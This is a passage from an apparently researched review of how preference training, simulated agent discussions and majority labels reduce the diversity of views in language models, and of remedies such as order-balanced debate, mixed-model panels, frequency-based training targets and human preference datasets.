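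Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, looked for differences between simulated individuals. In one task, 150 simulated people each named, twice, the colour they associated with each of 199 words. A population counts as diverse if its members' answers differ more from each other than each member's answers differ between attempts. Real people scored 15.82. Every model scored far lower, and preference training lowered the score by a further 0.495 on average. In the other task, simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The measure was the probability that the group held more than one concept of the same thing, which for real people was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered this probability by 0.079 in the models.

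The effect of preference training on colours is statistically clear but is only 3% of the human score, so most of the missing variety must have another cause. All the models had 7 billion parameters, and the Gemma pair only partly followed the pattern. The study is still relevant to simulated data because four of its five pairs compare a model trained on AI preferences with one that wasn't. The fifth pair used human feedback, but the model without preference training gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues excluded it from both tasks. They therefore can't say whether AI preferences reduce a model's variety more than human ones do.

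Neither task concerns values, but *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites a finding by Sorensen and colleagues that models without preference training reflected the values of different countries better than models with it.

### Training towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) report the experiment closest to training on agreed answers. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers representing opposite ends of a cultural dimension. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each end of six dimensions, they trained a separate copy of a model to prefer that end, then tested it on new questions, including some about work and family, two topics left out of the training.

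The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning. The last column shows the averages for a fix that Dierking and colleagues tried afterwards, in which they trained the model to match answers to descriptions of both sides.

| Share of new questions on which the model | Before | After one-sided training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| favours the trained side when nobody specifies a view | 50% | 100% | 90% |
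| follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| recognises which answer fits either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The change spread far beyond the training questions. On work and family, the trained models favoured the trained side 99% of the time. They also favoured it when answering in their own words, although they were trained only on multiple-choice questions. On a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced and 7 most strongly favours the trained side, their unprompted answers moved from 4.0 to 6.1. A model trained on agreed answers about carbon taxes might therefore change its answers about zoning or farm subsidies, if it associates those topics with the same underlying value.

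Dierking and colleagues also ran RLHF with labels that disagreed. With unanimous labels and the weakest penalty, the model favoured the trained side on 92% of new questions. With a quarter of the labels reversed, it did so on 93%. The figure dropped only when 45% were reversed, to 70%. Each question had one pair of answers, and the program reversed the labels on a random selection of questions. Nothing distinguished those questions from the rest, so the reward model learned the general leaning and applied it nearly everywhere. Suppose simulated groups settle 75 of 100 dilemmas in favour of the environment and 25 in favour of growth. Unless the 25 have something recognisable in common, a model trained on these results may learn to favour the environment in almost all 100, even though a developer might consider the dataset balanced enough.

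The 70% result shows that a small difference in reward can strongly favor one answer when the penalty is weak. The reward models trained on 55/45 labels gave the two answers nearly equal scores, with a median gap of at most 0.01. But at a penalty weight of 0.001, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by 22,000. The answer to each question then depends almost entirely on which side has the higher score. By the paper's figures, that was the majority's side on about two thirds of new questions.

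These percentages count the questions on which the trained side is the more probable answer, so a model that answered 60/40 on every question would score 100%. The majority's view dominates across questions, but the percentages don't measure how much probability the other view keeps on any one of them. The strongest RLHF runs also damaged the models. On average, the models put only 41% of their probability on the two permitted answer letters, and a third of their free-text answers were malformed. Each setting had a single training run, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

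The effect of training can look smaller when a model already favours one side. A further test used US survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. The untrained model already gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time. After training towards one group or the other, models took that group's side on 93% of new political questions.

Dierking and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, Murthy and colleagues compared models that others had released, and Samanta and colleagues tested reasoning. None of them trained a model on the conclusions of a simulated society and then measured its pluralism. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one on answers that simulated groups had agreed on and the other on individual human judgments. It would then compare how many reasonable views each copy covers, how well it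 follows a requested view and how closely its answers match a surveyed population. Without that comparison, the claim that simulated consensus makes models less pluralistic is an inference from two separately tested findings, that discussion makes agents' answers one-sided and that one-sided labels make models one-sided.

### When the trained model supplies the next agents

A developer may use the newly trained model to run the next simulation. Vaid and Whillans conclude from earlier studies that personas run on alignment-trained models already cluster around a consensus, so the second group of agents would probably start with less disagreement than the first.

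The formula shows how this could build up even without majority labels or conformity among the agents. Suppose the original model leans 60/40, the agents vote in proportion to the current model's leaning, and $\beta$ is 1. The table gives the share of environmental answers after each round of simulation and training.

| Procedure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
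| Train the original model afresh each time | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| Continue from the latest model | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% | 99.8% | ~100% |
| Train the original afresh, with half the votes from people who split 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 73% | 75% | 76% | 76% |

In the second row, the odds square in every round because the reference and the votes both carry the previous round's leaning. In the third row, human votes limit the shift, and the model settles at about 76%, which is well above the 60% in the human data but not close to unanimity. Human votes don't limit the shift if the developer continues from the latest model each time. Every round of labels still favours the same side, and the multipliers accumulate until the other side has almost disappeared.

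Rare views can also disappear by chance. If 1% of a model's answers express some position and the developer keeps 100 answers at random, the probability that none of them expresses it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A model trained only on a sample without that position has no examples of it to learn from, and its own answers are unlikely to bring it back in the next round. Keeping the original human answers in every round gives the position a way to return.

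Murthy and colleagues raise this danger for models trained on synthetic preferences, citing Shumailov and colleagues (2024) on the "collapse" of models trained repeatedly on generated data. They also cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who propose accumulating real data alongside synthetic data to avoid collapse. The arithmetic above supports that advice, but in preference training the developer also has to return to the original model, or the old leaning keeps compounding.

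### One default and many views

Developers want narrowing on shared norms such as the one against theft, where a 100/0 result is correct. Preference training has other benefits. Kirk and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF handled instructions unlike those in training much better than models fine-tuned on examples, at least on the harder of their two tests.

A model can also hold one view and describe several. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default, provided the user can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest meat recipes to a stranger but should stop once it learns that the user is vegan. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single model to set out several viewpoints in one answer, which works even with fairly small models. Optimisation is therefore compatible with variety when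 it rewards answers that cover the reasonable positions rather than answers that take the majority's side.

The results on steerability only partly support this reply. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, it favoured the trained side almost completely at every penalty weight. At a weight of 2, it could still follow either side on more than 80% of questions, but at 0.05 it could do so on fewer than 25%. A model can thus have a firm default and still be steered towards other views, but one-sided training doesn't guarantee this.

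The multiple-choice figures may also overstate how deep the loss is. Near the end of fine-tuning, Llama models chose the trained side's option almost every time, even when told to choose the other. But when they had to argue for the other side in their own words, their answers still leaned toward it, scoring 4.9 on the seven-point scale, down from 6.3 before training. The repair then restored nearly all of the lost ability in a few updates and usually left the default in place. Part of that recovery may be because the practice questions were worded similarly to the test.

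That repair needs examples of both sides, which Dierking and colleagues had because every question in their dataset came with two opposed answers. If a developer's simulated society has dropped the accountant's case for growth, the developer would have to get it from somewhere else before the model could be trained to recognise it. The default still matters after a successful repair, because a user who asks about the carbon tax without mentioning any values will usually get only the majority's side.

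## Ways to keep disagreement in the simulation and the data

A developer who wants the accountant's case for growth to reach the training stage has to preserve it through the earlier stages. The model's prior makes the agents' first answers similar, reading one another's answers makes them more similar, and the labels may then record only the majority's answer. Each available remedy addresses one or two of these causes, so the right choice depends on where most of the disagreement is lost.

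### Three changes to the prompt

Fadel and colleagues tested three changes to what agents read and write, with the same 108 combinations of model, topic, seed and network as the ordinary discussions.

The first strategy, Private Anchor, has each agent write a public reply and a private one that no other agent reads. A program then calculates an anchor for each agent, which is a weighted average of the agent's private stance and its neighbours' average public stance. The private stance gets 75–95% of the weight, rising to 95% when several neighbours move the same way just to follow the group. A judge model checks whether each change in the private stance came with a reason, and the program excludes changes without one from the anchor. The prompt for the public reply tells the agent to favour its own view and states the weight.

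In Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate, the program removes names from the arguments agents see, merges near-duplicates, sorts the rest by side and adds a note that the number of arguments is not a reason to favor a side. If one side has nearly vanished, agents see its recent texts again. Each agent answers twice, with a different side's arguments first each time. It changes its stance only if both answers move it in the same direction, and then by the smaller of the two shifts. If the factory worker is at −⅓ and the two answers are at 0 and +⅓, the new stance is 0. If the answers are at −⅔ and +⅓, the worker stays at −⅓. Agents that have not moved for two rounds must also answer a devil's advocate.

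In Role-Grounding Reasoning, each agent writes an observation from its own role, such as a nurse's account of patients in a heat wave, and argues from it. Agents are not allowed to give agreement as a reason.

In the table, "one side empty" counts the groups that lost more variance than the same agents did alone and in which all agents that held a stance at the end were on the same side. The last column covers only runs in which the variance halved.

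| Strategy | Variance in round 10 | Runs above baseline | One side empty | Average round when variance had halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.113 | – | 53 | 2.84 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 46 | 3.88 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 0.169 | 68 of 108 | 36 | 2.85 |
| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 5 | 3.95 |
| Role grounding | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 47 | 3.64 |

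Variance in the baseline groups was about 0.21 lower when agents read one another than when the same agents were alone. Order-balanced debate recovered a little over half of that loss, and the other two strategies recovered about a third or less. None of the three was designed to recover the variance that agents lose even when alone.

Most of the strategies delayed the halving of variance by about one round. That figure understates the benefit of order-balanced debate, whose advantage over the baseline was as large in round 10 as in round 2. Order-balanced debate also left far fewer groups with one side empty. However, a rule that accepts only the smaller of two moves slows every change of mind, including those prompted by a good argument. Fadel and colleagues did not measure argument quality and acknowledge that a strategy may only make agents less responsive. They also chose the threshold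 for recalling a vanishing side on the same runs, and the model that scored the stances helped to decide which changes the agents made.

The private replies lost half their variance as early as the baseline did. The agents' private views were therefore converging along with their public ones, so a developer who stored only the private replies would gain little.

Ten baseline groups had kept at least as much variance as the same agents alone. The strategies seemed to harm these groups, leaving less variance than the baseline in 35 of 40 comparisons. Much of this is probably regression to the mean, because a group selected for an unusually varied result will tend to look less varied when run again, whatever the prompt. When Fadel and colleagues looked at other seeds for the same models, topics and networks, each strategy kept more variance than the baseline in about half of the runs. These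 runs give no evidence that the strategies either harm or help groups that already stay varied.

Role grounding also made an agent's role easier to identify from its text. In round 10, a classifier succeeded 74% of the time with role grounding, compared with only 18% in the baseline discussions, which is barely better than guessing. Part of that gain must come from the compulsory sentence about the role, and how identifiable the roles were was not clearly related to how much variance a group kept. Still, a group that has agreed on a carbon tax may keep giving both the nurse's reasons and the accountant's, which helps if the aim is an answer that covers several considerations.

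### Asking for variety

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested simpler ways to increase diversity, using seven models and 100 questions from real users. Another model extracted the separate opinions from each response, and Yao measured how far apart they were in meaning. Telling the models to consider diverse perspectives or raising the sampling temperature made almost no difference. Giving each agent a one-sentence occupation had about 2.5 times the effect of assigning a personality description, the best simple alternative. Adding age, race, gender and location to the occupation lowered diversity in three of the seven models.

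Discussion removed much of the diversity that personas had added. Detailed personas raised the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% over no persona when agents answered alone, but by only 15% when five agents talked for three rounds. Telling the agents in a discussion to seek disagreement did not produce a wider spread of opinions than a neutral instruction did.

Asking a model for variety works if it writes the alternatives together. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked models to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single output, and compared these with sets of four independent responses on the two scales of the World Values Survey. At least one response favoured traditional values in 60% of the sets written together, compared with 15% of the independent sets. For survival values, the shares were 53% and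 30%.

The difference probably arises because independent answers are generated without access to one another, so each tends towards the same default. When the model writes four answers in a row, it can make each one differ from those before it. The technique therefore reduces the prior's influence on the first answers, but it doesn't measure how many people hold each view or protect the views once agents start discussing them.

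### A different model for each value

If agents converge because they share one model's prior, using several models might preserve more disagreement. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested this in 120 simulated policy deliberations. In each one, three agents argued for one policy option each. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator was assigned a value, such as security, pragmatism or simplicity. In the baseline, Mistral-7B played every role. In the mixed version, each evaluator ran on a different model with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

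Sela measured first-choice concentration, which compares the votes for the most popular option, $v_{\max}$, with an even split of seven votes over three options:

$$\text{concentration} = \frac{v_{\max} - 7/3}{7 - 7/3}$$

This measure is 100% if all seven evaluators agree, and it can't fall below 14.3%, because seven votes over three options always give one option at least three votes. The table also converts the averages back into votes.

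| Question | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% (5.6 votes) | 46.1% (4.5 votes) |
| Housing | 46.0% (4.5 votes) | 22.9% (3.4 votes) |

On housing, the mixed panels split almost as evenly as possible, but the additional disagreement probably does not represent human perspectives. Three evaluators assigned the same value, security, behaved differently in the child welfare debates. The one running on Gemma2-9B consistently voted for established methods, while the one running on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often drifted into arguments about performance. Since they shared a value, much of that difference must come from the models.

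Mistral-7B's votes also suggest this. When it played every role, public housing won 23 of 25 housing debates, and intensive family support won all 25 child welfare debates. In the mixed panels, Mistral-7B played only the pragmatist, and it chose those options 91% and 94% of the time. Pragmatism may favour both, but a simpler explanation is that Mistral-7B kept its own preferences and the other models had theirs.

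A developer could rotate the models through the roles to test whether the votes follow the assigned values or the models. If they follow the models, the panel represents the priors of seven models rather than the assigned values. Sela did not run this test but names it as a next step. A second single-model baseline would also help, because another model might have agreed with itself less than Mistral-7B did.

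Sela also tried weighting each evaluator's vote by how well its reasoning fitted its assigned value, as scored by Claude Sonnet 4. Concentration on child welfare fell further, to 40.8%, but on housing it rose to 26.6%, because the evaluators with the best scores there tended to favour the same option. Filtering for quality can therefore remove disagreement if weaker models happen to represent some views.

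These panels address a single model's prior, but not the leanings that models share. Zhang and colleagues compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries. In English, nearly all the models' answers favoured secular and self-expressive values, and their range covered only 41% of the people's preferences. The panels avoided social influence only because the evaluators worked separately. In an earlier version of Sela's system, evaluators read one another's critiques, and many switched to whichever option nobody had criticised.

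### Choosing what the agents read

Another approach leaves the agents alone and filters the texts that pass between them. In 2024, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, proposed diversity pruning. After each round, a program keeps only the $k$ responses that differ most from one another, and the agents read only those before they answer again. In practice, the program measures difference as the distance between embeddings. If $g(z_i)$ is the embedding of response $z_i$, it looks for the set $S$ of $k$ responses that maximises

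$$\sum_{i,j \in S} \lVert g(z_i) - g(z_j) \rVert$$

If 20 agents make the case for the environment in similar words and five make different points, the repeated case fills most of every prompt. Pruning similar responses reduces it to one or two places. Estornell and Liu prove, under simplifying assumptions, that pruning makes a group less likely to settle on an error that at least half its members share. In their experiments, pruning also made models less likely to repeat the majority's answer.

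The method was tested only on questions with correct answers. Alone, it was less accurate than ordinary debate in 13 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in one, though many of the differences were small. Pruning helped when combined with a relevance filter and a step that corrected errors. This makes sense, because the response that differs most from the others may be wrong or off topic.

Patel later proposed keeping every response but giving less weight to those that resemble the others. Each response's weight is proportional to 1 minus its average similarity to the rest. Suppose two responses favour the environment and have a similarity of 0.95, and a third favours growth and has a similarity of 0.85 to each of them. Their weights are in the ratio 0.10 to 0.10 to 0.15, so the response favouring growth gets 43% of the vote instead of 33%. On school arithmetic problems, the method's accuracy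 gains were no larger than the variation between runs.

For questions of value, pruning and reweighting both reduce the effect of repetition, which can let a majority win without a better argument. Neither can bring back a position that no agent holds. Both also change the proportions of stances, so a developer who wants the data to match a population should prune or reweight only what agents read and count the stances separately. Embeddings can place opposite stances close together, so selecting by stance label is safer than selecting by embedding.

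### Keeping the split in the data

A majority label discards minority views even if the simulation has preserved them. The developer can store every stance on a question, how many agents held it, their reasons, and whether they gave those reasons before or after reading what other agents wrote. The developer can then use the reasons to write answers that set out several views, the agents' personas to train a model to answer from a requested perspective, and the frequencies of the stances as a training target.

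To train on frequencies, let $q_k$ be the share of agents with stance $k$ and $p_k$ the probability that the model gives that answer. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

which is lowest when every $p_k$ equals $q_k$. A 15–10 split among the agents therefore trains the model to answer 60/40. The shares need to come from several answers to the same question, because single labels that disagreed only across questions did little to stop Dierking and colleagues' models from favouring the majority's side.

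This removes the distortion that majority labels cause, but it reproduces any distortion in the frequencies. Developers can keep social influence out of the frequencies by counting only the answers that agents give before reading one another's, and treating later rounds "as arguments, not votes", as Fadel and colleagues put it. Those first answers still reflect the model's prior.

Later rounds of discussion can still add material. Yao compared agents that answered three times alone with agents in a group discussion. On average, 79% of the kinds of opinion in one set of answers had no close match in the other, compared with about 30% between two random halves of the same set. A developer could therefore search the discussions for further arguments without counting the stances in them.

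A related choice is which candidate answers a judge picks from. Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying to train two Llama models towards each end of the two value scales, with GPT-4o picking the preferred answers. When the candidates were independent responses from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance. When one model wrote the candidates together, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also scored the results, so the exact win rates are uncertain, but both sets of candidates had that advantage. The experiment shows that a view has to be among the candidates before a model can learn it. Each training run targeted only one value, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to represent several.

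### Asking people

Human answers don't start from a language model's prior, so using data from people addresses the cause of lost diversity that the other remedies leave in place. Two public datasets record who preferred what, so a developer can see disagreement instead of an average.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people about themselves and their values, then had them talk to 21 language models, often about something controversial in their own community. In the first turn, participants rated up to four models' responses from 1 to 100. Zhang and colleagues later built Community Alignment, in which annotators choose the best of four responses. For the opening turn, a model writes three of the four together to make them differ in values.

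| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, from five countries |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Pay per hour | £9 | $28–90 |

PRISM cost less than complaints about the expense of human annotation suggest. The task took 70 minutes on average, so participants' pay, excluding fees, computing and staff, came to about £16,000, or roughly 58 pence per comparison. Community Alignment must have cost far more. If each comparison took four minutes, close to the pace in PRISM, wages alone would have been between $0.4 million and $1.4 million.

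Because PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, the dataset shows how people differ but rarely how they split on the same question. The sample also leans towards white, Western and educated people. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the detailed profiles to fine-tune models for individual users. Community Alignment does record splits, but a group of ten gives only a rough estimate. If 10% of a population holds a view, about 35% of random groups of ten will include nobody who holds it.

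Human raters also can't choose an answer that nobody shows them. The candidate responses from 21 models that failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were PRISM's own. Asking raters for reasons partly makes up for this, because they can say what was missing. In Community Alignment, 44% of comparisons include an explanation. In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, participants wrote what they wanted a model to do and avoid in response to a given prompt, so a developer can see which values lie behind a disagreement.

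The public can also help write the principles a model follows. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, did this with Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), members of the public proposed guidelines and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) regards this as a step towards more democratic alignment, since the public's version performed at least as well as the developer's, but objects that it is still a kind of majority rule. A guideline that most people reject never reaches the model, even if a substantial minority supports it.

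OpenAI collected views on its rules for model behaviour from over 1,000 people worldwide. It adopted some of the changes they suggested, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also published the participants' input, which lets other developers train on views that OpenAI did not adopt.
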